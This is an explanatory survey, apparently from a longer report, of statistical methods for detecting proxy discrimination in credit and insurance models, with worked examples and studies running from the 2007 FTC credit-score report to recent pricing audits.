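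*De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions*, a 2024 study, added an artificial bias to real US mortgage data and found that a machine learning model could reproduce the bias without using the group as an input. The study also cautions that some models may not be flexible enough to tell certain groups apart, and that some groups may differ too little for any model to do so, so a failed prediction alone doesn't show which is the case.

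Feldman and colleagues are optimistic that as algorithms get better at finding the subtle patterns that lead to biased decisions, auditors can use the same algorithms to find the bias. This helps only if the auditor's classifier is about as powerful as the lender's. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022), a study of US mortgages, lists "triangulation" of excluded characteristics as one way that better statistical technology can affect groups differently. A lender that upgrades its model may therefore pick up group information that an older audit missed.

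A powerful classifier can also fail for lack of data. A country might have a million address codes, each with the same number of residents. Everyone at a given code belongs to the same group, but the groups are scattered among the codes at random. The code determines a person's group, so the lowest possible balanced error is zero. An auditor with a sample of 10,000 people has seen only about 1% of the codes. The auditor can only guess the group of anyone at the other codes, so the measured error will be about 0.495.

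Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020), in *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*, prove that if the data are detailed enough to tell every person apart, there is always some possible population in which the inputs determine the group but no auditor with a limited sample can detect it. This is a worst case, and real neighbourhoods are usually more predictable because people at nearby addresses tend to resemble each other. The problem is more serious for inputs that are nearly unique to each person, such as a device identifier or a complete list of purchases. Gitiaux and Rangwala also show that adding random noise to the data rules out the worst cases. The auditor's estimate then improves with the square root of the sample size, but it describes the noisy data rather than the original.

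The choice of groups matters too. Suppose white women, white men, non-white women and non-white men each make up a quarter of the applicants, and the only input is whether an applicant has a particular qualification.

| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Non-white | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Both | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The qualification doesn't predict race or sex, so separate tests for each give a balanced error of exactly 0.5. But an employer who requires it will accept 60% of white women and 20% of non-white women. The lowest error for a test that compares these two subgroups is 0.30, so it flags the data. Feldman and colleagues suggest treating combinations of protected attributes as groups, which handles cases like this one. These groups are smaller, though, which makes the shortage of data worse.

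### The certification experiments

Feldman and colleagues tried the test on three datasets. The smallest comes from *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a Supreme Court case about a promotion exam for firefighters.

| Dataset | People | Protected attribute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ricci | 118 | Race (white or non-white) | Eligible for promotion |
| German credit | 1,000 | Age (split at 25) | Good or bad credit |
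| Adult income | 48,842 | Sex | Earns more than $50,000 a year |

The researchers used the original version of each dataset and 20 versions altered by a repair procedure that removes group information to varying degrees. On each version they trained three kinds of classifier: logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, and naive Bayes, a simple method that treats the inputs as independent within each class. They trained each kind to predict the protected attribute and measured its balanced error, then separately trained it to predict the outcome and measured the ratio of the two groups' selection rates. If the test works, data with an error above the threshold should never lead to predictions with a ratio below 80%.

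This was nearly always true. Only a few results, all very close to the threshold, were wrongly certified, and Feldman and colleagues attribute these mistakes to error in estimating the minority's selection rate. Some results just on the other side of the threshold had ratios below 80%, which suggests that the threshold was not much stricter than necessary.

Feldman and colleagues flagged many versions of the data on which a particular classifier's predictions passed the 80% rule. This is to be expected from the theorem, since a flag concerns what some decision rule could do. They report that for every version they flagged, at least one of the three classifiers had a ratio close to or below 80%. So in these datasets, the flags identified disparities that ordinary models produced, or nearly produced, without anyone trying to discriminate.

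The evidence for the certificates is weaker. All three original datasets led to decisions that failed the 80% rule, so only versions the researchers had altered deserved a certificate. A certificate is supposed to hold for every possible classifier, but they checked it against only three simple ones. The Ricci results are especially uncertain because the test set was a third of the data, or about 39 people.

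One result from the income data shows how a classifier can miss group information that the inputs still contain. For some repaired versions of the data, naive Bayes predicted sex with a balanced error of 0.5, which is no better than chance. Yet the selection ratio in its income predictions kept improving as the researchers removed more group information. If the inputs had contained no information about sex, the ratio would already have been close to 100%.

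The researchers also had to drop every input whose values have no natural order, because their repair procedure works by ranking values. In the income data, one dropped column gives a person's place in the family, with values such as "husband" and "wife". An employer who kept that column would know the sex of many applicants, and a certificate for the reduced table would not apply to the employer's data.

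## Finding which inputs act as proxies

Feldman and colleagues' test gives one result for a whole table of inputs. A lender whose data fail the test still has to work out which inputs reveal group membership. Most practical screening measures how strongly each input on its own is associated with the protected attribute. This finds obvious proxies, but it can miss inputs that reveal the group only in combination, or only for a few people.

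### How lenders screen inputs

Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors for *The Fair Lending Model*, a study of how US lenders check their models for discrimination. At most firms, reviewers first read through the list of inputs, strike out protected attributes and ask whether each remaining input is "intuitively related to credit worthiness". The firms then use a quantitative review to find inputs that are "highly correlated with a prohibited basis". Many firms record the results in the green, yellow and red lists that Sharma mentions. They ban red inputs from models and analyse yellow ones further. Green inputs have a clear and defensible relationship to credit.

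The colours combine a measurement of association with a judgment about whether the input is justified, so a green label doesn't mean that an input carries little group information, as credit scores show.

Lenders also have to decide for themselves how much association is too much. One lawyer told the interviewers that regulators offered "no metrics" for disparate impact tests, and Sharma describes a similar gap for proxies, where practitioners rely on their own judgment. Ceccon and colleagues make the same complaint about recent regulation of high-risk AI, which requires companies to look for bias but doesn't specify how. The law article *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) considers a legal cap on an algorithm's total "proxy power", a measure that also accounts for the outcome.

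Practice varies widely because there is no common standard. One lawyer's firm often skipped statistical testing for models built on ordinary credit data, partly because it wasn't sure what it would change. The interviews left out smaller institutions and state regulators, so they may not represent the whole industry.

### Correlation, mutual information and kernel measures

Correlation measures how well a straight line describes the relationship between two numbers, on a scale from −1 to 1. An analyst can apply it to a protected attribute by coding the two groups as 0 and 1. In the two-lender example, where 80% of A and 20% of B live in the North, the correlation between district and group is 0.6.

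Correlation is quick to compute, but it can miss relationships that aren't linear. Suppose half of group A works 20 hours a week and the other half works 60, while everyone in group B works 40. Both groups average 40 hours, so the correlation between hours and group is zero, even though you can tell a person's group from their hours.

Mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about the group from learning the input, detects relationships of any shape:

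I(X; G) = Σ p(x, g) log₂ [p(x, g) / (p(x) p(g))]

The sum runs over every combination of an input value x and a group g. The fraction compares how often a combination occurs with how often it would occur if the input and the group were unrelated. When two groups are the same size, the uncertainty about a person's group is one bit, which is the most that one yes-or-no answer can resolve. In the example above, working hours provide the whole bit. In the two-lender example, the district provides 0.28 bits.

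Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, computed this measure for the Adult income data, which Feldman and colleagues also used. The input most closely associated with sex was "relationship", a person's place in the household, with a score of 0.271. For race, it was native country, with a score of 0.094.

Mutual information is hard to interpret without knowing its maximum, so these scores may not be as low as they look. The score for relationship matches a calculation with natural logarithms instead of base 2. On that scale, the maximum for sex is 0.635, because a third of the people in the data are women. Relationship therefore removes about 43% of the uncertainty about sex.

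A contingency table, which counts the people in each combination of categories, is more revealing. All but one of the 19,716 husbands in the data are men, and all but three of the 2,331 wives are women. The overall score is moderate because the other 26,795 people have values such as "own child" or "not in family", which are much weaker predictors of sex.

For numeric inputs, an analyst must first estimate a probability distribution. Pelegrina, Couceiro and Duarte (2023) consider this impractical in most cases. In *A Statistical Approach to Detect Sensitive Features in a Group Fairness Setting*, they instead use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a kernel measure that compares people in pairs.

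1. Score how similar each pair's input values are. A common choice, the Gaussian kernel, gives 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as the values move apart.
2. Score how similar each pair's group labels are.
3. Subtract the averages from both sets of scores, then check whether pairs that are similar on the input also tend to be similar on the group.

In matrix form, the estimate is tr(KHLH)/(n − 1)², where K and L are the tables of similarity scores for n people, H subtracts the averages, and tr adds up the diagonal of the result.

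The working-hours example shows why this works where correlation fails. Suppose the kernel is narrow enough to give any two people with different hours a similarity of almost 0. The average similarity is then 0.5 for pairs within A, 1 for pairs within B and 0 for mixed pairs. If hours were unrelated to group, the three averages would be equal. With a suitable kernel, HSIC is zero only if the input and the group are independent, a result that *Learning Fair Canonical Polyadical Decompositions using a Kernel Independence Criterion* (2021) attributes to Gretton and colleagues. HSIC also works on inputs made up of many numbers. *FairSplit* (2026), for example, applies it to a protected attribute and a model's embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each case.

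A score above zero is harder to interpret. *Kernel Dependence Regularizers and Gaussian Processes with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) warns that the score depends heavily on the choice of kernel and on the units, so recording the same working time in minutes instead of hours can change it. Pelegrina and colleagues use a normalised version to make inputs comparable. The method also requires a lot of computation, as Pérez-Suay and Camps-Valls (2016) point out in *Sensitivity Maps of the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion*. It needs two tables with an entry for every pair of people, or about 2.4 billion entries each for the Adult data.

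All three measures can rank inputs, but none has a natural cut-off. Statistical significance is a poor substitute, because in a dataset as large as Adult a correlation of 0.01 is significant at the 5% level. Pelegrina and colleagues, who measure each input's association with the outcome rather than the protected attribute, set their threshold at the median. A lender that used the median to screen for proxies would flag about half its inputs, whether the data held many strong proxies or none.

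### Inputs that reveal the group only together

In Weerts and colleagues' terms, a simple proxy is a single input that reveals a protected attribute, and a complex proxy is a combination of inputs that does. They give the example of a school that used to admit only boys. Many women may have graduated since it changed its policy, so attendance alone doesn't reveal a person's sex. But anyone who went there and is old enough to have left before the change must be a man.

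Each input in a complex proxy can also carry no information about group membership on its own. In the variation on the two-district example, members of A live at odd numbers in the North and even numbers in the South, and members of B do the reverse. Correlation, mutual information and HSIC with group membership are zero for the district alone and for the house number alone, but the two inputs together determine everyone's group.

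Khodadadian, Nafea and colleagues (2021), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection*, call this synergistic information. They compare it to an encrypted message and its key, which are both needed to read the text. They distinguish it from unique information, which only one input provides, and shared information, which both provide.

Inputs that share information cause the opposite problem for screening. If a file contains both a postcode and the nearest bank branch, an analyst may flag both, but removing only one leaves most of the information about group membership in place. The same overlap limits "drop-one" analysis, in which a lender removes one input at a time, retrains the model and checks whether disparities shrink. Most of the people Black and colleagues asked about reducing disparate impact named drop-one analysis as their main method, though one engineer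 said it "doesn't work anymore" for complicated models.

Checking every combination of inputs soon becomes impractical, since a file with 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. Weerts and colleagues recommend testing a set of inputs with a method like Feldman and colleagues', using the same type of classifier as the company's model. They also suggest subgroup discovery, a family of search methods for finding parts of the data where an input reveals an unusual amount about the protected attribute. A full search takes too much computation for large files, so these methods often use shortcuts and may miss some subgroups.

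Proxies are particularly hard to find in location data. Weerts and colleagues note that some advertising technology can locate a person to the nearest metre, which is enough to tell which of two adjacent bathrooms they used. An analyst would need a map of such places to recognise the coordinates as a proxy for sex.

### What averages hide

Suppose 2% of women and no men belong to a women's college alumni group. The best guess from this input is "woman" for members and "man" for everyone else. This is wrong for 98% of women and no men, so the balanced error is (0.98 + 0)/2 = 0.49. If there are equal numbers of women and men, the correlation is 0.10 and the mutual information is about 0.01 bits. The input looks harmless by all three measures, even though membership reveals with certainty that a person is a woman.

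The measures are correct, because membership reveals almost nothing about the other 99% of people. But even with a low average score, a hiring model could mark down every member, and everyone it harmed in this way would be a woman.

The test in Sharma's November 2026 paper looks for the part of an input that reveals the most about a protected attribute, instead of taking an average. Upstart, Sharma's employer, funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods. The test has four steps.

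1. Divide the input into regions. Each category of a categorical input is a region, and a numeric input can be split into ranges that each hold, say, a tenth of the people.
2. Calculate the group's share of the people in each region.
3. Take the highest share.
4. Flag the input if that share is at least T = Bπ/(1 − π + Bπ), where π is the group's share of the whole population and B is the strength of evidence the analyst requires.

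The test flags a region when group members are at least B times as likely as other people to fall in it. The formula for T comes from Bayes' rule, because at this threshold the odds that someone in the region belongs to the group equal B times the odds for the population as a whole. With B = 19, the threshold is 0.95 for a group that makes up half the population and 0.37 for one that makes up 3%. A fixed threshold of 0.95 would require members of the smaller group to be about 614 times as likely as others to fall in the region, instead of 19 times.

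The alumni group easily reaches the threshold, since all its members are women, but the district in the two-lender example doesn't. Members of group A are four times as likely as members of group B to live in the North, so the district passes unless the analyst sets the threshold B at 4 or lower. At B = 19, the district would pass Sharma's test, and the lender that approves only applicants from the North could use it. The test is designed to find inputs that reveal a lot about a small group of people, and it can miss inputs that reveal a moderate amount about everyone.

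The analyst also needs to run the test for every group, including majorities. Weerts and colleagues describe a country without same-sex marriage, where people who have only same-sex relationships are always recorded as never married. If 30% of heterosexual people have also never married, gay people are only about three times as likely as heterosexual people to be in that category, so a test for gay people at B = 19 doesn't flag marital status. A test for heterosexual people does flag it, because everyone in the "married" category is heterosexual.

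### Results on artificial and real data

Sharma compared the test with other measures on artificial inputs for 10,000 people, 20% of whom belonged to the group. At B = 19, the threshold was 0.826. One input was a "smooth ramp", whose higher values steadily became more common among group members. Another had a "local pocket", in which group members were concentrated in one tenth of the range. The third was a rare yes-or-no value that applied to 1% of people. These are the average results at the strongest association for which Sharma tabulates figures:

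| Input | Highest group share | Mutual information | Correlation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth ramp | 0.95 | 0.315 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Local pocket | 0.91 | 0.147 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Rare value | 0.92 | 0.014 | 0.19 | 0.51 |

The highest group share was the only measure that was similarly large for all three inputs. But the comparison understates how well AUC can detect the local pocket, because Sharma ranked people by the raw input, which assumes that membership rises or falls steadily along the scale. A classifier that could recognise the pocket would reach an AUC of about 0.74. On the rare value, it would do little better than Sharma's figure, because that value affects too few people to change any average much.

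The test can also miss a smooth ramp. At a weaker setting, the ramp's highest group share was 0.81, just under the threshold. But its AUC was 0.91, so an auditor using a predictability test would consider it a strong proxy.

On the Adult data, also at B = 19, Sharma flagged "husband" as a proxy for men and "wife" as a proxy for women, as the contingency table would suggest. The test also flagged work in private household service, although its correlation with sex was only 0.09. Only 242 people held this occupation, and 94% of them were women.

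For Asian and Pacific Islander people, who make up 3% of the data, the test flagged nine countries, including the Philippines, China and India. Mutual information, which doesn't distinguish evidence for membership from evidence against it, scored the United States higher than any of them. People from the United States are less likely than average to belong to the group, and there are so many of them that this weak evidence adds up to a high score.

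The test can flag a value as a proxy for a small group even when most people with that value don't belong to the group. It flagged the Dominican Republic as a proxy for the racial category "other", although only 20% of the people from there belonged to it. The threshold was about 14% because the category makes up only 0.8% of the data. Sharma's formula requires the same strength of evidence for every group, but the resulting certainty about an individual's membership varies widely.

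### Small regions and false alarms

The size of the regions affects what the test can find. If an analyst puts each person in a separate region, the highest group share is always 100%. If the regions are too large, the test can miss small pockets where the group is concentrated. Suppose a group makes up half the population, and everyone in a pocket containing 1% of the population belongs to it. In a region that holds a tenth of the population, the pocket raises the group's share only from 50% to about 55%. A pocket that straddles two regions is also diluted in both. Sharma suggests sliding a window along the input to avoid this, but the analyst then has to check almost as many overlapping regions as there are people.

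A protected group can make up a high share of a small category by chance. For example, an input might have 1,000 categories of five people each and no connection to a group that makes up half the population. Each category would have a 1 in 32 chance of containing only group members, so about 31 of them would.

Sharma guards against this by comparing the threshold with a cautious lower estimate of the group's share instead of the share itself. The method starts from the standard Jeffreys prior and takes the 5th percentile of the resulting distribution for each region. Five group members out of five give a lower estimate of only 0.69. For the women's alumni group, 20 members would give 0.91, below the 0.95 threshold, and 40 would give 0.953, just above it. On the Adult data, Sharma also left out categories with fewer than 30 people. This excluded Laos, although all 23 people from there were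 Asian or Pacific Islander.

The lower estimate applies to one region at a time, so the risk of a false alarm still grows with the number of regions. Adding protected attributes, subgroups and combinations of inputs raises the risk further, and Weerts and colleagues warn that some apparent proxies will then be accidents of the sample. Sharma also advises correcting for multiple tests, but the lower estimate uses the 5th percentile however many regions the analyst searches. The analyst could use a stricter percentile when there are more regions, but would then miss more small pockets. The analyst could also search for revealing regions in half of the data and check them in the other half.

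### Choosing the strength of evidence

B = 19 is only an illustration, and Sharma uses a lower value elsewhere. In census data from California, people in the racial category "some other race" made up 11.7% of the population but at least 29% of those without a high-school diploma. Sharma flagged education as a proxy at B = 3, which gives a threshold of 28%. At B = 19 the threshold would be about 72%, and education would not be flagged.

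Sharma recommends that companies choose B according to their own position and expertise. They can use two values of B to sort inputs into low, medium and high risk, which gives the coloured lists a numerical basis. But a company that wants to keep a profitable input can also choose a value of B that allows the input to pass. Using the formula makes the choice visible and ensures it is applied consistently, but doesn't show that it is right. If an input fails, Sharma proposes adjusting the input's values to reduce the group information they contain, instead of deleting the input.

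### Logical definitions

Some researchers define proxies through logical rules, which avoids having to decide how much association is too much. In *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, Sonna and Grastien (2025) call an input a proxy if, in some context, its value lets one deduce the protected attribute with certainty. The context is a condition on the other inputs that must not determine the protected attribute on its own. At least one real person must also be able to fit the description.

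Their example comes from the German credit data, in which no single woman wanted a car loan. Among applicants for car loans, being single therefore implies being a man, so marital status is a proxy for sex in that context. The definition also covers the odd and even house numbers, since a house number alone gives no information about the group but determines it once the district is known.

A logical rule fails if it has a single exception. One woman in the Adult data is recorded as a husband, so "husband" doesn't strictly imply "man", even though it is correct for the other 19,715 people. A rule can also hold only because the dataset is small. The German credit data cover 1,000 people, and one woman who was single and applying for a car loan would break the rule.

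## Testing whether an input predicts the outcome only through the group

Correlation, mutual information and Sharma's test all measure what an input reveals about the group, but they don't show why the input is useful to a lender. In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) count a neutral practice that harms a protected group as proxy discrimination only if its usefulness to the decision-maker comes "at least in part" from its link with the group.

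They imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group. The Facebook group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of certain cancers. Its members are more likely to have a family history of these cancers, so membership predicts claims. Membership would probably stop predicting claims if the insurer knew each applicant's genetic risk. The insurer is therefore discriminating by proxy on genetic information, even if nobody at the company knows why the model picked that input.

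Membership would also predict race well. But it would predict claims about equally well among applicants of the same race, so Prince and Schwarcz don't think the insurer is discriminating by proxy on race, even if Black applicants end up paying more. A test of whether the input predicts race would flag it anyway.

### Two reasons a district can predict default

In the two-lender example, 80% of group A live in the North and 80% of group B live in the South. Suppose that 10% of A's members and 20% of B's members default, wherever they live. Suppose instead that 10% of Northerners and 20% of Southerners default, whichever group they belong to.

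| | Only group matters: North | Only group matters: South | Only district matters: North | Only district matters: South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Group B | 20% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Everyone | 12% | 18% | 10% | 20% |

If only the group matters, the default rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12% in the North and 18% in the South. A lender that can't see the group will find the district useful, but the district makes no difference within either group, so it predicts default only through the group. If only the district matters, the gap between North and South is ten points both overall and within each group.

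The district reveals the group equally well either way, so a predictability test can't distinguish the two situations.

### The coefficient-shift test

A real file has too many inputs for an analyst to compare default rates within every combination of them. The usual shortcut is to fit two regressions, one without the group and one with it:

default = μ + φ × South + other inputs

default = μ′ + φ′ × South + κ × B + other inputs

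"South" is 1 for people who live in the South district and 0 for everyone else, and "B" is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. The coefficient-shift test compares φ, the estimated effect of living in the South when the regression leaves out the group, with φ′, the estimate when the regression includes it. If φ′ is much closer to zero than φ, much of the district's predictive power came from the group.

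Economists call the difference omitted-variable bias. In a linear regression it has an exact formula:

φ − φ′ = κ × δ

Here κ is the difference in default rate between B and A, and δ is how much more likely Southerners are than Northerners to belong to B, both after allowing for the other inputs. In the example, δ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If only group matters, κ is ten points and the coefficient shifts by six points, the whole gap between the districts. The coefficient doesn't move if only the district matters, because κ is then zero.

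A predictability test measures something like δ in the formula but leaves out κ. If κ is zero, revealing the group does not help an input predict the outcome.

Many real cases will fall between the two extremes. Suppose the default rate is 10% for members of A in the North, living in the South adds five points, and belonging to B adds another five. The overall rates are then 11% in the North and 19% in the South. Of the eight-point gap, five points remain within each group. The other three are the district's proxy effect, which arises because B makes up a larger share of the South.

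The test works poorly for the strongest proxies. If all of A lived in the North and all of B in the South, no one could compare districts within a group or tell from the data whether district or group mattered. In the example, the comparison depends on the 200 people who live where the other group is the majority.

κ also depends on what else is in the file. If members of B default more often because they have less wealth, and the file doesn't record wealth, κ will include the effect of wealth. Johnson, Foster and Stine (2016), in *Impartial Predictive Modeling and the Use of Proxy Variables*, argue that fairness has a precise definition only when the analyst observes every relevant variable.

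### Averaging the group out

*Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) uses the same comparison to build models without proxy effects. Its method, which Prince and Schwarcz recommend, starts by including the forbidden attribute in the model.

1. Fit the model with the group included, so that the other inputs no longer get credit for predicting it.
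2. Keep all the coefficients.
3. When making a prediction, replace the person's own group with the population average.

In the mixed case, the fitted model predicts 10%, plus five points for the South and five for B. Half the applicants belong to B, so the method adds 2.5 points for everyone in place of the five for B. It therefore predicts 12.5% for the North and 17.5% for the South, whereas a blind model would predict 11% and 19%. If only group matters, the method predicts 15% for everyone, regardless of district.

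The predictions are less accurate than the blind model's, which use the district as a proxy for the group. But a lender that banned the district would predict 15% for everyone in the mixed case too, and miss a real difference in risk. Pope and Sydnor claim that their method gives more accurate predictions than such bans do. They illustrate the method with data from the Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services system, which US states use to identify unemployed workers who are likely to run out of benefits.

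Insurance researchers have a closely related idea called discrimination-free pricing, which Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, credit to Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022). It is easiest to see next to the price a blind insurer would charge a customer with inputs x:

blind price = Σ P(g | x) × expected cost given x and g

discrimination-free price = Σ P(g) × expected cost given x and g

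Both prices are sums over the groups g and differ only in their weights. The blind price uses P(g | x), the probability that someone with these inputs belongs to each group, which is what a predictability test tries to estimate. The discrimination-free price uses the same group shares for every customer, so how well the inputs predict the group no longer affects the price.

Prince and Schwarcz acknowledge several difficulties with Pope and Sydnor's method. A company has to collect the data it isn't supposed to use, and if it learns that the forbidden attribute is highly predictive, it may be tempted to discriminate on purpose. A court might also object to a model that explicitly uses race during fitting. They also cite Altenburger and Ho's caution that the method may not suit cases where the disparity comes from bias. For example, if a lender's records overstate defaults in the South, the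 averaged model will overstate them too.

They also suggest that regulators could require a plausible causal explanation for the inputs a model relies on most, and they report that New York's insurance regulator has introduced such a requirement for life insurers. They reason that an input with a causal link to the outcome can't be acting as a proxy. The mixed case is a counterexample, because living in the South could cause some defaults while also standing in for membership of B.

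### The credit-score studies of 2007

In 2003 Congress ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Federal Reserve to study whether credit scores act as proxies for race and other protected attributes. The FTC's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007) examines how car insurers use credit history to predict claims. African Americans in the data tended to have low scores, with 26% in the lowest-scoring tenth of all customers and 3% in the highest-scoring tenth.

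Within each racial and ethnic group, people with lower scores generally cost insurers more, so the scores couldn't be predicting claims solely through race. They could still be a partial proxy where groups with low scores also had higher claims for other reasons, which was possible for three of the four main types of cover. On collision cover, for example, insurers paid out 43% more for African Americans than for non-Hispanic whites after allowing for risk factors other than the score. On the fourth type, damage to other people's property, only Asian customers had significantly higher claims (κ above zero in the formula), and their scores were about average (δ close to zero).

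The FTC then estimated how much riskier the lowest-scoring tenth of customers were than the highest-scoring tenth, with and without controls for race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income.

| Type of cover | Risk ratio without controls | Risk ratio with controls |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily injury liability | 2.20 | 2.10 |
| Collision | 2.03 | 1.93 |
| Comprehensive | 1.95 | 1.74 |

The largest shift was for comprehensive cover, which includes theft. The FTC warned against drawing strong conclusions from it because the data had no good measure of how theft risk varied by location. Race may have been a proxy for that risk.

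Using credit scores raised the predicted risk of African Americans by an average of 10% in the models without controls and 8.9% in the models with controls. For Hispanics, the increases were 4.2% and 3.5%. The FTC measured the proxy effect as the difference between the two increases, 1.1 percentage points for African Americans and 0.7 for Hispanics, and called it small. It found proxy effects of similar proportions for several other inputs, including how long someone had been a customer.

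Nearly nine tenths of the increase for African Americans therefore remained after the FTC removed the proxy effect. The Consumer Federation of America (2007) quoted a lawyer at the National Consumer Law Center who accused the FTC of playing down its own findings about racial impact. The two sides emphasised different numbers. The 10% is the total increase in Black customers' predicted risk from using the scores, and the 1.1 points are the part of it that came from the scores standing in for race. The same groups pointed out that other factors might explain the link between credit and claims, and the FTC said it didn't have enough evidence to choose between the explanations.

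The data came from five insurers with 27% of the market in 2000, according to the trade publication insideARM. One of the five commissioners dissented, saying she distrusted "the integrity of the underlying data set".

For the *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), Federal Reserve staff linked 301,536 anonymous credit records to demographic data from the Social Security Administration and built their own scoring model. They refitted the model on people of a single race instead of adding race as a control. Everyone in that sample is the same race, so an input can't gain any weight from predicting race.

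The scores barely changed, so the Federal Reserve concluded that none of the model's inputs was a substantial proxy for race or ethnicity. Yet Black and Hispanic people had lower scores on average, and Black borrowers repaid less reliably than other borrowers with the same score.

When Federal Reserve staff refitted the credit-scoring model on a single age group, the scores of older people rose and those of younger people and recent immigrants fell. They traced the change to the length of a person's credit history, which was partly a proxy for age. This input also predicted repayment among people of similar age, so deleting it would have made the model less accurate. The Federal Reserve suggested keeping it but giving it the weight it had in the model fitted on a single age group, which is close to what Pope and Sydnor later proposed.

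### Upstart's within-group test

Lenders can run a simpler version on one input at a time. Upstart's *Detecting and eliminating proxies in underwriting models* describes how the company checks its inputs, using first names as an example. People called James and Mary might repay less often than people called Michael and Jessica. James and Mary were popular names in the 1950s and the other two in the 1990s, so the names might predict default only through age. If so, the difference would disappear among people of the same age.

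Upstart says it measures how well each input predicts default or early repayment among all applicants, then repeats the measurement within a demographic group. It combines the two results into a "normalized proxy score". A low score means the input loses most of its predictive power within the group, and so may be a proxy. The company's account doesn't give the formula or thresholds. Upstart doesn't record its applicants' demographics, so it estimates them from surname and location, which adds error to the comparison.

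Unlike Sharma's test, this test uses the outcome. It doesn't use the lender's model, and Upstart considers this an advantage because the test can catch a proxy that the model might later use.

Testing inputs one at a time can miss combinations. In the earlier variation on the two-district example, the district and the house number reveal the group only together. If A defaults at 10% and B at 20%, the default rate is 15% in each district and for both odd and even house numbers. Neither input predicts default on its own, so neither has any predictive power to lose within a group. A model that combines them can still charge everyone in B more.

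### Testing insurers' prices

In a 2023 draft rule for life insurance, Colorado's insurance division proposed applying the coefficient-shift test to prices by fitting one regression with estimated race and one without. A change in a non-traditional input's coefficient between the two would count as evidence that the input might contribute to unfair discrimination. Huang and Hooker argue that auditors who run such tests usually calculate the statistical uncertainty incorrectly.

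The textbook formula for a standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary between samples, treats departures from the regression line as random noise with the same spread everywhere. But a pricing algorithm gives the same customer the same quote every time, so its quotes depart from the line only because the algorithm is more complicated than the regression. For example, if an insurer adds a surcharge in certain territories, and many of them have mostly minority residents, the departures will be larger in those territories.

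Huang and Hooker instead use a "sandwich" estimator, which accounts for the size of each departure and the inputs that go with it. They tried both formulas on quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois, estimating how much more each charged in minority areas. The corrected standard errors ranged from 0.685 to 1.775 times the textbook ones. Since some were smaller and others larger, auditors can't fix the problem by enlarging every standard error.

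The coefficient-shift test has a further problem. The uncertainty of the shift is

Var(φ − φ′) = Var(φ) + Var(φ′) − 2 Cov(φ, φ′)

Both regressions use the same prices, so the two estimates tend to rise and fall together. Error they share cancels out when one is subtracted from the other, just as faulty scales can still give the right weight for a coat if you weigh someone with and without it. Huang and Hooker say that standard practice treats the estimates as independent and so drops the last term, the covariance, which makes the shift look far more uncertain than it is.

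They attribute this problem to deterministic prices, but it also arises with noisy outcomes. Two regressions on the same outcomes share the noise, so their coefficients are correlated. The FTC avoided the mistake in 2007 by estimating the uncertainty of the shift from 500 resampled versions of its data.

The Illinois quotes come from a 2017 ProPublica investigation and cover 923 ZIP codes. They are all for the same imaginary customer, a 30-year-old female schoolteacher with excellent credit and no accidents who drives a 2016 Toyota Camry. Huang and Hooker counted 104 of the ZIP codes as minority because at least half their residents were not white. They tested whether the state's measure of average insurance losses in each ZIP code acted as a proxy for minority status.

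Under the usual formula, none of the 34 insurers had a statistically significant shift in the coefficient. Including the covariance reduced the standard error by 92% on average, and all 34 shifts became significant. For Metropolitan Property and Casualty, the coefficient on losses shifted by 12.5%, which was 1.34 standard errors under the usual formula and 15.73 under the corrected one. The significance threshold was 1.645. Huang and Hooker also required a shift of more than 10%, a minimum they chose themselves, and flagged the 16 insurers that met both conditions.

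The FTC fitted its regressions to claims, but these are fitted to prices, so a shift means something different. Suppose only group affects default in the district example, and a blind lender sets its prices from the districts' default rates of 12% and 18%. In a regression of defaults, the district's effect disappears when the auditor adds group. In a regression of prices, adding group doesn't change the district's effect, because everyone in a district pays the same price. A lender whose only input is a pure proxy would therefore pass. The district's effect shifts in the price regression only if prices also differ between groups in a way the auditor's other variables don't explain.

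### Conditional demographic parity and the three verdicts

Huang and Hooker also measured those unexplained price differences directly. Demographic parity for prices requires every group to pay the same on average. Conditional demographic parity requires this only among people with the same legitimate risk factors X:

E[price | X, group A] = E[price | X, group B]

The strict version requires the whole distribution of prices to match, but Huang and Hooker compare only averages. The result depends on which factors count as legitimate. The blind lender just described satisfies the condition if the district is one of them. Otherwise it fails, because its prices reflect an average default rate of 13.2% for A and 16.8% for B.

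In Illinois, the average quote was 35.5% higher in minority ZIP codes than elsewhere ($482 versus $356), although the state's measure of losses was only 11.6% higher. After controlling for that measure and for whether the ZIP code was in Chicago, Huang and Hooker found that all 34 insurers charged more in minority areas, by $34 to $158 a year at the average premium of $370.

To decide whether a gap is acceptable, they use equivalence testing, a method from drug regulation for showing that two medicines have nearly the same effect. An ordinary significance test starts by assuming there is no gap. In a large dataset it will detect trivial differences, and in a small one it can miss serious ones. An equivalence test starts by assuming that the gap is too large, and the company passes only if the data show otherwise. With a tolerance of $18.51, which is 5% of the average premium, some invented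 results would lead to these verdicts:

| 90% confidence interval for the gap | Equivalence verdict | Significance test |
|---|---|---|
| $4 to $12 | Pass | Gap detected |
| −$5 to $40 | Insufficient information | No gap detected |
| $25 to $50 | Fail | Gap detected |

An insurer with too little data can't pass by default, as it could under a significance test.

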